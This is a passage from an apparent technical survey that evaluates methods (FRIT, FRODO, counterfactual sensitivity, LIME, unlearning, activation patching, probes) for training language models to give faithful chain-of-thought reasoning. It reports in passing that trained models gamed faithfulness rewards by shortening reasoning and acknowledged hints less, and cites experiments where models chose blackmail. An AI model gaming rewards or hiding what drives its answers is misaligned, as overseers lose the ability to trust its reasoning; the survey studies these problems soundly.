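3. **Continue.** The model writes the remaining steps and an answer, starting from the altered step.
4. **Test.** If the answer differs from the original, the step counts as causally important and the program keeps it.
5. **Regenerate.** If the answer is the same, the program deletes the original step and everything after it. The model rewrites them until it reaches the original answer again, and the program tests the new step.
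6. **Build the pair.** The finished chain of thought becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is the preliminary chain of thought with one random step replaced by an irrelevant fact. Both end in the same answer.

The rewriting prompt requires the language model to preserve the fact's meaning and also contradict the original step, which is often impossible. In one of the prompt's examples, a sentence about a research team's plans for tomorrow becomes "Tomorrow, the Moon will orbit the Earth," which is out of place but doesn't contradict the original. The replacements are therefore a mix of errors and distractions, and a model may react differently to each kind.

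Swaroop and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B in three rounds of DPO. Each round used 480 prompts and new pairs generated from the current model. They measured faithfulness as the average share of reasoning steps that pass the test in step 4. The table gives percentages with standard errors over four runs. GSM8K and SVAMP contain math word problems.

| Model | Dataset | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
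|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | GSM8K | 63.2 ± 0.8 | 66.6 ± 0.3 | 35.0 ± 0.8 | 42.6 ± 1.1 |
| Mistral | SVAMP | 43.9 ± 1.0 | 45.4 ± 1.2 | 82.0 ± 1.4 | 82.2 ± 1.4 |
| Mistral | StrategyQA | 83.9 ± 0.7 | 84.7 ± 0.9 | 27.4 ± 1.0 | 29.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen | GSM8K | 32.9 ± 2.6 | 33.6 ± 5.0 | 91.4 ± 1.0 | 96.0 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen | SVAMP | 26.9 ± 3.1 | 27.3 ± 3.2 | 95.5 ± 0.9 | 96.0 ± 0.6 |
| Qwen | StrategyQA | 39.6 ± 4.6 | 41.1 ± 2.4 | 44.0 ± 7.5 | 50.0 ± 7.5 |

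Faithfulness rose in all six rows, but only Mistral's gain on GSM8K is clearly larger than the noise. Qwen's gain there is 0.7 points, with a standard error of 5.0 on the second figure alone. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the gains in accuracy came from greater faithfulness. Yet Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 4.6 points with almost no change in measured faithfulness, so training probably improved accuracy in some other way.

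The highest faithfulness scores are also suspicious. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, and Mistral answered only about 27% of them correctly, well below what guessing would achieve. A model whose answers are unstable or garbled will score high on this test, because nearly any change produces a different answer. As with changes to the prompt, an answer can also flip by chance, and the test has no control in which the original step stays and the model only rewrites what follows. If rewriting alone changes the answer 20% of the time, a step that doesn't matter has a 20% chance of passing. Step 5 makes such false passes more likely, because the program keeps trying new steps until one passes.

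The score depends heavily on whether the model rewrites the steps after the altered one. Swaroop and colleagues found that, before training, 63.2% of Mistral's steps on GSM8K counted as important when the model rewrote the later steps, but only 24.1% did when the later steps were left unchanged. In the apple example, a model that still sees "3 + 2 = 5" after the altered step can copy the 5. Swaroop and colleagues attribute the version with unchanged later steps to Lanham and colleagues, who in fact let the model rewrite them.

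### What DPO can learn from the pair

Here is what a FRIT pair might look like for the apple problem:

- **Chosen:** Alice has 3 apples. Bob gives her 2. 3 + 2 = 5.
- **Rejected:** Alice has 3 apples. Nine minus four is five. 3 + 2 = 5.

Anyone can pick out the rejected response without knowing anything about the model. The program inserts a fact, keeps the old answer and assigns the label without measuring whether the rejected reasoning is unfaithful. If every preliminary step passes the test the first time, the chosen response is the preliminary chain of thought, and the inserted fact is the only difference between the chosen and rejected responses. On StrategyQA, Mistral wrote 3.4 steps on average and 83.9% of steps passed. If steps passed independently, every step would pass the first time for more than half of the questions.

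To see what DPO does with such a pair, split the log-ratio $h$ in its loss into a part for the reasoning $R$ and a part for the answer $a$:

$$h(R,a) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(R \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, R)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, R)}$$

The reasoning term measures how likely the model is to write this reasoning. The answer term measures how likely the answer is given that reasoning, and only this term concerns causal faithfulness. Both responses end in 5, so DPO can lower its loss through the answer term by making 5 less likely after the corrupted reasoning, which would make the answer depend more on the written reasoning.

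But DPO can lower the loss equally well by making the out-of-place sentence less likely, which is probably easier because the sentence is longer than the answer and clearly doesn't belong. A model that learned only this would write fewer stray facts, but its answers would not depend any more on its reasoning. A developer could check for this by computing the reasoning and answer terms separately on held-out pairs. If only the reasoning term separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, training has only taught the model which text to avoid.

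FRIT already produces a better rejected response but discards it. When a step fails the test, the program has a chain of thought that the model wrote, with the final answer the pair needs and a step that the test showed made no difference. Pairing this with the regenerated version would give two natural texts that differ in the measured property. They could also differ in length or vocabulary, so the developer should check how well a classifier can distinguish them using only the text.

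The replacement facts may also distort the labels. Macar and colleagues altered sentences in the reasoning of models that faced a choice about whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other models or contexts, had almost no effect on what the models did, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacements that the same model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or whistleblowing. A FRIT step may therefore fail the test only because the replacement was easy to ignore. Sampling alternative steps from the model, and keeping those that differ in meaning, would make the test fairer.

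### Training the answer directly

An earlier method, FRODO, keeps the two terms apart by using two models. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to write reasoning and another to answer from it. They used DPO to train the first model to prefer correct reasoning over both irrelevant reasoning and counterfactual reasoning, which leads to a different answer. A larger language model wrote all these examples. A reader can tell the chosen and rejected texts apart here too, but this does less harm because the pairs are meant to teach correctness, which is visible in the text.

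Paul and colleagues trained the answering model to depend on the reasoning by using three losses. The first rewards the correct answer after correct reasoning. The second rewards the wrong answer after counterfactual reasoning, so that the model can't succeed by answering from the question alone. The third is meant to keep the correct answer's score higher after correct reasoning than after counterfactual reasoning, although the formula in the paper has its sign reversed.

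Paul and colleagues then replaced correct reasoning with counterfactual reasoning written by GPT-4 and measured how far accuracy fell. A larger fall means that the model relies more on the written reasoning. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the fall on StrategyQA was 32.2 points with ordinary chain-of-thought training and 39.9 with FRODO. With FRODO minus its counterfactual loss, the fall was 34.6 points, so that loss accounts for most of the increase over ordinary training. They do not report the same measure without DPO, so it is unclear whether the preference pairs contributed to the model's reliance on its reasoning.

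*Counterfactual sensitivity regularization* needs neither pairs nor a second answering model. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, have the model write its reasoning $T$, then use a small editing model to make a corrupted copy $T'$, for example by changing a plus to a minus. A checker confirms that the edit has broken valid reasoning. The loss is

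$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y^* \mid x, T) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, T)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x, T')\big)$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the answer probabilities move when $T'$ replaces $T$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Training thus rewards the model for being right with the original reasoning and for changing its answer with the corrupted copy.

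On GSM8K, a corruption changed the answer for 85.1% of correctly answered questions, up from 22.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy slipped from 81.3% to 80.5%. These gains are far larger than FRIT's, but the metric is very close to the training objective. Tests on kinds of edits not used in training give better evidence. After the model was trained on corrupted arithmetic operators, corrupting words such as "all" and "some" changed the answer in 64.2% of cases, compared with 8.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Answers also became more stable under paraphrase, so the model had not simply become sensitive to any edit.

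The loss rewards any change in the answer, whether or not the new answer follows from the altered step. One edit changes 20 − 8 = 12 to 20 + 8 = 12. An ordinary model still answers 12, while the trained model answers 28, which does follow from the new sum. But the ordinary model may have copied the 12 from the end of the edited line, in which case its answer would also depend on the reasoning, yet the metric would count it as insensitive. The edited line is also visibly false, so a model could earn the same reward by detecting false equations and avoiding the answers they state. Akter and colleagues found that always using the same operator swaps made training vulnerable to such shortcuts. The editing model, which varies its edits, reduced the problem.

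### When a robust reasoner fails the test

All of these methods count an unchanged answer as a fault, but a model may keep its answer because it detected the mistake. Paul and colleagues saw this when they gave altered reasoning to GPT-4. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 21 points, compared with 56 for ChatGPT. GPT-4 often identified the altered steps as wrong and then reasoned correctly, which lowered its faithfulness score.

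Newer reasoning models recover even more reliably. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open-weight models partway through problems that all of them could solve. They inserted wrong steps, false facts or unrelated text from Wikipedia, and sampled eight continuations each time. The models nearly always reached the right answer in most of the eight continuations, although the smallest did worse. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy after as many as five wrong steps. The models expressed doubt much more often just after an interruption. One model, given a passage about slavery in the middle of an arithmetic problem, wrote that its problem was "about a two-digit number" and returned to it.

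FRIT's test would label almost every step these models write as unimportant, even though their answers may depend heavily on the reasoning, including the sentence where the model notices the mistake. If a model can keep reasoning after a step is altered, the test can't distinguish a model whose answer doesn't depend on its reasoning from one that uses the reasoning closely enough to correct the mistake. Forcing an immediate answer would prevent that correction, but models rarely have to answer that way in use.

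Paraphrasing has a similar problem with these models. It lowered accuracy more consistently than any other intervention, whereas Lanham and colleagues found almost no effect in 2023. The original wording may have carried hidden information, but von Recum and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt. The models then continued in the same confident style and checked their work less. About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 8% after a paraphrase.

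Training on a test that counts recovery against a model should discourage recovery, and there is evidence that it does. *CRoS* compares several corruption tests as extra rewards in GRPO, using Gemma 3 4B and a collection of logic puzzles and games. With the mistake test as the extra reward, 12% of responses contained self-corrections such as "wait", compared with 18% when the model was rewarded only for correct answers. On a number puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

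Rewards based on cutting the reasoning short had a different side effect. The reasoning's average length fell from 1,890 tokens to 350 with early answering and 316 with CIR, and fewer of the remaining steps were informative. This is a predictable way to game the reward, because when reasoning reveals nothing until its last line, cutting it anywhere earlier changes the answer. Training that made answers more sensitive to the reasoning also made the models less likely to acknowledge hints. The share of answer-changing hints they acknowledged fell from 20.2% before training to 4.8% with early answering and 10.7% with CIR.

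Yu and colleagues had reported better results with CIR. They found that rewarding only correct answers lowered CIR on 19 of 40 tasks. Adding CIR to the reward raised it again at similar accuracy, and the intermediate steps became more concrete. They trained Qwen2.5 models on tasks from the same collection, so the side effects may depend on the model or the training details. A developer who uses this reward should at least track how long the reasoning is and how much it reveals.

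*CRoS* proposes shuffling the steps instead of removing or falsifying them. The reward increases as shuffling lowers the probability of the answer, so a model can't gain by writing less in each step. Acknowledgment of hints rose to 34.0%, but the trained model also did worst of all on sycophancy and was less willing to decline questions it could not answer. A frozen copy of the original model computes the reward, so the reward measures how much the original model would rely on the order of the steps. The model in training may use them differently.

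Some good steps should not change the answer. Suppose the model ends the apple problem by checking that 5 − 2 = 3. The check would matter if the sum were wrong, but here it only confirms the model's answer. FRIT would probably mark it as unimportant and regenerate it. Akter and colleagues' method also did worse when the reasoning contained more than one route to the answer, since breaking one route leaves the other intact. Requiring every step to change the answer therefore penalizes checking and redundancy, which make reasoning reliable.

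A better label would account for how the model recovers from an altered step. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) separates recoveries in which the text gives a valid argument for the final answer from those in which it does not, and finds evidence that the two have distinct mechanisms. Suppose Alice has 3 apples, and a step is altered to say that Bob gave her 4 more instead of 2. The model might answer 7, or write that Bob actually gave her 2 and answer 5. Both responses are consistent with the model using the text. If it continues as though 4 were correct and then answers 5, the answer did not come from the text. A developer could label only this silent recovery as unfaithful, which would leave the model free to correct mistakes openly.

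## Labelling with attribution, unlearning and activation patching

If an experimenter deletes "Paris is in France" from a model's written reasoning, the model can still use the fact because its weights also store it. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the fact was irrelevant. Three other labelling methods examine the network more directly. *Attribution* scores how much each word of the prompt contributed to an output. *Unlearning* changes the weights so that the model loses a piece of knowledge. *Activation patching* overwrites part of the network's internal state while it runs.

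### Scoring the words behind an output

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, is an attribution method that needs only the model's output probabilities. A program blanks out a random selection of the prompt's words, records how probable the original output $y$ has become, and repeats this hundreds of times. It then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log P(y \mid z) \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

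Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ stayed in the prompt and 0 if the program blanked it out, and the weight $w_i$ is the word's score. LIME assumes that the effects of different words roughly add up. This fails when, for example, either of two words is enough to produce the output. LIME also relies on the model's behavior on prompts full of gaps, which are rare in normal use.

Integrated gradients needs access to the weights. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the program moves these numbers in small steps from a blank prompt $x'$ to the real prompt $x$. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to each number. The score for number $i$ is

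$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the log-probability of the output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the blank prompt to 1 at the real one. A word's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers. All the scores together equal $F(x) - F(x')$, so they account for the whole difference between the blank prompt and the real one. But the prompts in between contain half-present words, which correspond to no text that anyone could type.

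LIME and integrated gradients can disagree even when both work as intended. Suppose $F = a^2b$, where $a$ and $b$ each represent a word and equal 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is blanked out. Blanking out either word takes $F$ from 1 to 0, so LIME gives the words equal scores. Integrated gradients also uses the values between 0 and 1, where $F$ is more sensitive to $a$, so it gives $a$ a score of 2/3 and $b$ a score of 1/3.

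### From word scores to preference pairs

Admoni and colleagues built preference pairs from both kinds of score. Their procedure is as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The model writes five explanations in reply to "Why did you make that choice? Explain briefly."
3. A program scores how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer, then does the same for each explanation.
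4. The program ranks the words by score and compares each explanation's ranking with the answer's ranking.
5. The explanation with the most similar ranking becomes the chosen response, and the one with the least similar ranking becomes the rejected response.

They measure similarity with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$. The table gives invented ranks for four words from a question about sailing, to which the model answers "windy".

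| Word | Rank for the answer | Rank for explanation A | Rank for explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| sails | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| windy | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| boat | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| calm | 4 | 4 | 1 |

For explanation A the squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. For explanation B they add up to 18, so $\rho = 1 - 108/60 = -0.8$. Explanation A has the higher $\rho$, so it becomes the chosen response.

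Real correlations are much lower. With LIME, the explanations that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for ECQA had a mean correlation of 0.185. The best of the five explanations averaged 0.318 and the worst averaged 0.051. With cosine similarity, which compares the scores rather than their ranks, the corresponding averages were 0.087 and 0.077. Admoni and colleagues chose rank correlation partly because it separates the explanations more widely.

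A wide spread in scores can come from noise as well as from differences in quality. The highest and lowest of five random draws from a bell curve are on average 2.3 standard deviations apart. If all five explanations were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.115, the best and worst would still differ by 0.27 on average, the gap that Admoni and colleagues found. LIME has some random error because it blanks out words at random, and a developer could measure that error by running LIME twice on the same explanation. Integrated gradients doesn't use random sampling, and its gap between best and worst was smaller, at 0.15.

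The labels also take a lot of computation to produce. LIME used 500 altered prompts for each of six texts (the answer and five explanations), so each question took 3,000 runs of the model, or about a minute. Integrated gradients used 25 steps per text. The full collection contains more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations, from two Llama models and four sets of questions. A similar comparison based on Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, takes about four minutes per question. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, found that it took too much computation for building training data and used it only for testing.

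The label depends on which words influenced the explanation, not on what the explanation claims. In the earlier example, a model copied 17 from an answer key and wrote algebra to match. If the key shaped both the answer and the algebra, the key will rank high in the attributions for both, and the explanation will score well even though it never mentions the key. Admoni and colleagues call the property they measure *self-consistency*. Some kinds of faithful explanation require it, but an explanation can have it and still mislead the reader.

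### What training on the word scores changed

Admoni and colleagues trained each model with DPO on the pairs from one dataset. They found that DPO worked better than SFT on the chosen explanations alone. An earlier version of the paper gives the following mean correlations for models trained and tested with LIME. ARC-Easy contains school science questions. The last column shows the untrained model's average when LIME is used to pick the best of its five explanations.

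| Model | Dataset | Before | After | Best of five, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ECQA | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Easy | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.257 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ECQA | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.350 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ARC-Easy | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.331 |

The means have margins of error of 0.002 to 0.004, so the larger model clearly improved, while the smaller one improved slightly on ARC-Easy and not measurably on ECQA. The larger model closed only 15% to 22% of the gap between its average explanation and the best of five. One possible reason is that Admoni and colleagues set $\beta$, DPO's penalty for drift, between 5 and 9, when values around 0.1 are common. Another is that much of the gap may be noise, which training can't turn into a real gain.

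After training on either dataset, the larger model's mean correlation also rose by about 0.02 on two question sets that it had not trained on. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by less than one percentage point for both models. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a three-point scale, and the models' average score was 2.92 before training and 2.88 after.

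Results were weaker for another family of models. With Qwen2.5-7B on ECQA, the best and worst correlations rose by less than 0.001 and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232. This is closer to no effect, though Admoni and colleagues describe it as the same pattern on a smaller scale.

### When attribution methods disagree

The gains did not carry over from one attribution method to the other. Admoni and colleagues trained models on integrated-gradients scores and then scored the models' explanations with LIME. Across eight comparisons, the change in mean correlation ranged from −0.005 to +0.004, with margins of error of about 0.005. They report that the gains also failed to carry over when they trained on LIME scores and evaluated with integrated gradients.

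The two methods also barely agree about which explanations are good. Admoni and colleagues report a top-one agreement of about 0.2 and a top-three agreement of about 0.6. They do not define these figures, but under the natural readings, random choices would produce the same values. If each method picked its favorite of five explanations at random, the two would pick the same one 1/5 = 0.2 of the time. Two random sets of three explanations out of five share $3 \times 3/5 = 1.8$ explanations on average, which is 0.6 of each set. If "top three" instead means that one method's favorite is among the other's top three, chance again gives 3/5 = 0.6.

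Agreement at chance level is a serious problem for the labels, because it implies that integrated gradients would reverse about half of the preference pairs that LIME produces. If both methods tracked faithfulness well, they would agree more often. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods capture distinct notions of which inputs matter, and the $a^2b$ example shows how this could happen. But random error in the scores would also lower the agreement. In either case, a developer who trains on one method's labels can't assume that the model's explanations have become more faithful in general.

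Admoni and colleagues defend their result by pointing out that cosine similarity also improved, although they had not trained on it. This is weak evidence because cosine similarity and the rank correlation use the same word scores, so if LIME's scores are wrong, both measures are wrong too. The improvements in cosine similarity were also tiny. On ECQA, the larger model's average rose from 0.0805 to 0.0810, with a margin of 0.0012, and on one of the question sets it had not trained on, its average fell slightly.

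A better check would test the word scores by changing the prompt. A developer could remove the three words that LIME ranks highest, separately remove the three that integrated gradients ranks highest, and see which removal changes the answer more often. If neither changes it more often than removing three random words, the developer should not use the scores for labelling.

### Approximate labels from one influential word

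Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used simpler labels that allow this kind of check. They hid each word $w$ of an input $x$ in turn and measured how much less probable the model's prediction $\hat{y}$ became:

$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

The explanations came in three styles, each based on the word with the largest effect. For example, the model might classify "I hate waking up early" as negative, with "hate" as the most influential word. An *attribution* explanation names that word, a *redaction* explanation repeats the sentence with the word blacked out, and a *counterfactual* explanation changes the sentence so that the prediction should flip, as in "I love waking up early".

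Doi and colleagues then tested each explanation in a fresh session. They removed the word it named, or submitted the sentence it proposed, and counted the explanation as faithful if the prediction changed. On a set of tweets, the constructed attribution explanations for Tulu 2 7B passed this test 34% of the time, while the model's own passed 12% of the time. The constructed explanations often fail because removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction, so Doi and colleagues call them pseudo-faithful. They were still good enough to use as training labels, which only have to be better than what the model already writes.

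SFT used 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to keep the models from forgetting other skills. The pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of two models, three classification tasks and three explanation styles. Tulu 2 7B's pass rate for attribution explanations of the tweets rose from 12% to 30%, close to that of the labels themselves. Training on correct classifications instead of explanations had little effect or lowered the pass rate in most cases, so practice on the task does not explain the gain.

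Training in one style also improved the others. For example, a model that had learned to name the word behind its prediction got better at editing the sentence to reverse that prediction. This is transfer between formats, whereas Admoni and colleagues looked for transfer between measurements and did not find it. All three styles draw on the same influential word, and all three tests involve editing the input and checking whether the prediction changes.

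Some of the gain may come from learning which words usually matter, as in Cheah and colleagues' yes-or-no task, since anyone can guess that "hate" made the sentence sound negative. A developer could estimate how much by training a second model on the first model's labels. If the second model identifies the influential words just as well, then identifying them doesn't require access to the first model's computation.

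### Removing the knowledge behind a step

Attribution leaves the weights alone, while unlearning changes them. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, test whether a model uses the knowledge that its reasoning states:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, once with reasoning and once without. Keep the question only if both answers match.
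2. Split the reasoning into sentences.
3. Train a copy of the model to make one sentence less likely.
4. Ask the altered copy for an answer, without any reasoning.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other sentences, starting from the original model each time.

If the answer changes in step 4, the sentence stated something that the model was using. The copy has to answer without reasoning because the written steps would restore the knowledge it had lost. Because the copy answers without reasoning, the two answers in step 1 must match. If they differ, the model may reach its answer in different ways with and without reasoning, and a test of one would not apply to the other.

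For step 3, Tutek and colleagues use *negative preference optimization*, which is close to DPO without a chosen response. With $h(y)$ defined as in the DPO loss, the loss for a sentence $y$ is

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\tfrac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,h(y)\big)$$

Lowering it makes the sentence less probable than it was under the original model. Another term keeps the copy's predictions close to the original's on four reasoning steps from other questions. The training changes only one matrix in each layer, a part of the network that earlier research had linked to stored facts. It targets only nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, because training on every word tended to destroy the model's ability to write reasoning.

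The result can take the form of a yes-or-no score or a graded one. The yes-or-no score is 1 for the whole chain of thought if unlearning any single step changes the answer. The graded score belongs to a single step $i$ and measures how much probability the answer $y$ lost:

$$s_i = p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M_i^*)$$

where $M$ is the original model and $M_i^*$ is the copy without step $i$. Suppose an answer starts with a probability of 0.80, and unlearning each of four steps leaves it at 0.75, 0.30, 0.78 and 0.85. The graded scores are 0.05, 0.50, 0.02 and −0.05. If another option overtakes the answer after the second step is gone, the yes-or-no score is 1.

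The yes-or-no score often can't rank several chains of thought for the same question, since they may all score 1 or all score 0. Sun and colleagues instead score each chain by the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, which would be 0.25 here. They have trained models on preference pairs ranked this way.

### How far to trust an unlearning label

Tutek and colleagues applied the test to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four question datasets. Unlearning at least one step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the chains of thought, depending on the model and dataset. In 12 of the 16 combinations, unlearning changed the answer more often than putting a mistake into the written reasoning did.

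A changed answer could also be a side effect of damage to the model. To check for this, Tutek and colleagues asked each altered copy 20 unrelated questions from the same dataset. On average, 95% to 99.5% of the answers stayed the same, and they conclude that the damage is small. But a chain scores 1 if unlearning any of its steps changes the answer, so each chain has several chances to score 1 by accident. On StrategyQA, unlearning one step in Llama 3 8B changed 4.3% of unrelated answers, and the chains had 8.5 steps on average. If the accidents were independent, about 31% of chains would score 1 by accident, which matches the measured rate. The same calculation for this model on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, gives 13%, well below the measured 40%.

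This estimate is probably too high, because accidental changes are likely to hit the same uncertain questions repeatedly. But it shows that a small amount of damage per step can matter. A control could correct for this by unlearning an equal number of steps from other questions and counting how often the answer changes anyway. The graded score needs the same control.

Tutek and colleagues also found that the more thoroughly they made a model unlearn the steps, the more often its answers changed, with a correlation of about 0.93. They take this as a sign that the reasoning was generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more damage, so the correlation would be high even if much of the effect were accidental. The reasoning that the altered copies wrote is better evidence. When a copy gave a new answer both with and without reasoning, a judge model found that its reasoning supported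 a different answer from before in 67% to 94% of cases. Random damage would be less likely to produce a new argument that fits the new answer.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may not have been using the step, but it may also have been able to reach the answer another way, or the unlearning may have failed. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their faithfulness rates as a lower bound. In a preference pair, this makes the label on the rejected response less reliable than the label on the chosen one, because a chain of thought that scores 0 may be just as faithful as one that scores 1.

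Participants' ratings of how strongly individual steps supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the graded scores. A weak correlation is expected if the property is latent, but noise in the scores would also produce one.

### Why unlearning fits arithmetic and code badly

Unlearning works best on facts that the model knew before it saw the question, such as which country a city is in. Tutek and colleagues chose question-answering tasks because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. Arithmetic is harder partly because a step such as "the total so far is 47" contains a number specific to the problem, which the weights never stored, so making the sentence less likely removes no knowledge that the model needed. Removing the skill behind a step such as "3 + 2 = 5" would also damage the model's ability to add, which would affect many other questions.

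Requiring both answers to match also means discarding the questions where written reasoning helps models most, which are long calculations that they often get wrong without it. Zaman and Srivastava, who used the same test on questions with hints, had to discard such cases too. The remaining problems are mostly ones that the model can solve without writing anything down.

Code should have the same problems. When a model traces a program and writes that `count` is now 3, that value depends on the program in the prompt. What a standard library function does is more like a fact, so unlearning might work for steps that state it. For most steps in a calculation or program trace, a better test is to change the written value and see whether later steps change.

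The compute needed for unlearning also limits its use. Labelling five chains for each of 6,000 prompts, with about eight steps per chain, would require about 240,000 separate unlearning runs, each followed by a new answer.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching changes a network's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every word of a prompt, and leaves the text and weights unchanged. An experimenter copies some activations from one run into another and observes the effect on the output. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned the results into training labels.

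Suppose the prompt is "Paris is the capital of", which the model completes with "France". The experimenter runs "Rome is the capital of" and saves the activations at "Rome" from one block of layers, then reruns the Paris prompt with the saved activations in place of the model's own at "Paris". If the output changes to "Italy", those layers carried the information about which city was in the prompt. If the output is still "France", replacing those activations was not enough to change it.

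Patching needs only three runs of the model per label, so it takes far less compute than unlearning or LIME. But it requires two prompts that match word for word except for the part under study. Such pairs are easy to write for prompts about capital cities but hard for a long question from a user. An unchanged output is also ambiguous, because the same information may reach the output through other words or layers.

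Li and colleagues split the layers into four blocks and collected equal numbers of changed and unchanged outcomes. They then trained an *explainer* model to predict the outcomes from the prompt, the location of the swap and the inserted activations. The explainer had to write whether the output would change and, if so, to what. In a related task, a multiple-choice question contained a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict how the answer would change without the hint. In both tasks, the model under study was Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often each explainer's whole statement was correct.

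| Explainer | Outcome of a swap | Effect of removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted that the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, although about half of the answers did change. Training made its predictions much more accurate, and Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain Qwen. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use its own internal states to explain itself in a way that another model can't.

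The hint task gives the clearer evidence for this. Both explainers saw only the text of the question and the hint, so Llama's score indicates how much of the label another model can learn from that text and from examples of Qwen's behavior. Llama was right more than half of the time, so it could learn a lot this way. Qwen's 25-point lead suggests that it was also using something about itself, such as which answer it would have given without the hint. The same comparison would show whether Doi and colleagues' models had learned about themselves or only about words like "hate".

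In the patching task, the explainers also received Qwen's activations, and Llama had to learn their format. This may explain its lower score more than any lack of self-knowledge does. Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this interpretation. They trained several models to describe what kinds of input, such as city names, activate particular directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations. Llama 3 8B, a close relative, scored 77.0 out of 100, while Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when it started with a component that already translated the activations into its own format.

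Similarity can still be useful when labels are hard to obtain, because a developer would need fewer of them to train a copy of the model under study than to train an unrelated model. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final performance at describing its own activations, whereas Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its lower final performance. However, the copy explains the original model, not itself. Li and colleagues kept the original fixed, so its measured outcomes remained valid, but the copy's computation changed during training.

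The results of activation patching would be easy to turn into preference pairs. For the Paris prompt, "the output changes to Italy" and "the output stays the same" are two responses to one question, and the experiment determines which is correct. But a model trained on these pairs would learn to answer questions about layers and swaps, which few users will ask. This skill may not improve ordinary explanations, since Cheah and colleagues' models still left out cues that they had learned to detect.

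## Using probes on the model's activations as the grader

Attribution and unlearning take many runs of the model to label one explanation, but reinforcement learning needs scores for thousands of responses at every step. A probe can score responses much faster, because it needs only a small calculation on the activations from a single run of the model over the text.

### What a probe's score means

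To train a probe, a developer collects texts with known labels, such as claims marked true or false. The developer runs the model on each text, saves the activations $z$ from one layer, and fits a formula that predicts the label from them. The simplest probe is

$$q(z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

where fitting adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the model itself stays the same. A score of 0.8 means that the probe gives the text an 80% chance of carrying the label. The labels therefore determine what the score is about, whatever name the developer gives it.

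A common measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Calibration depends on their values. A probe is calibrated if 80% of the examples it scores at 0.8 are positive, and likewise for other scores.

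Building a preference pair requires knowing only which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores. Suppose a model can either correct a doubtful claim or withdraw it, and a different probe scores each action. If the withdrawal probe's scores are all 0.2 too high, training will favor withdrawing claims that the model could have corrected. Each probe could still have a perfect AUROC on its own examples, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

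### Belief suits a probe better than faithfulness

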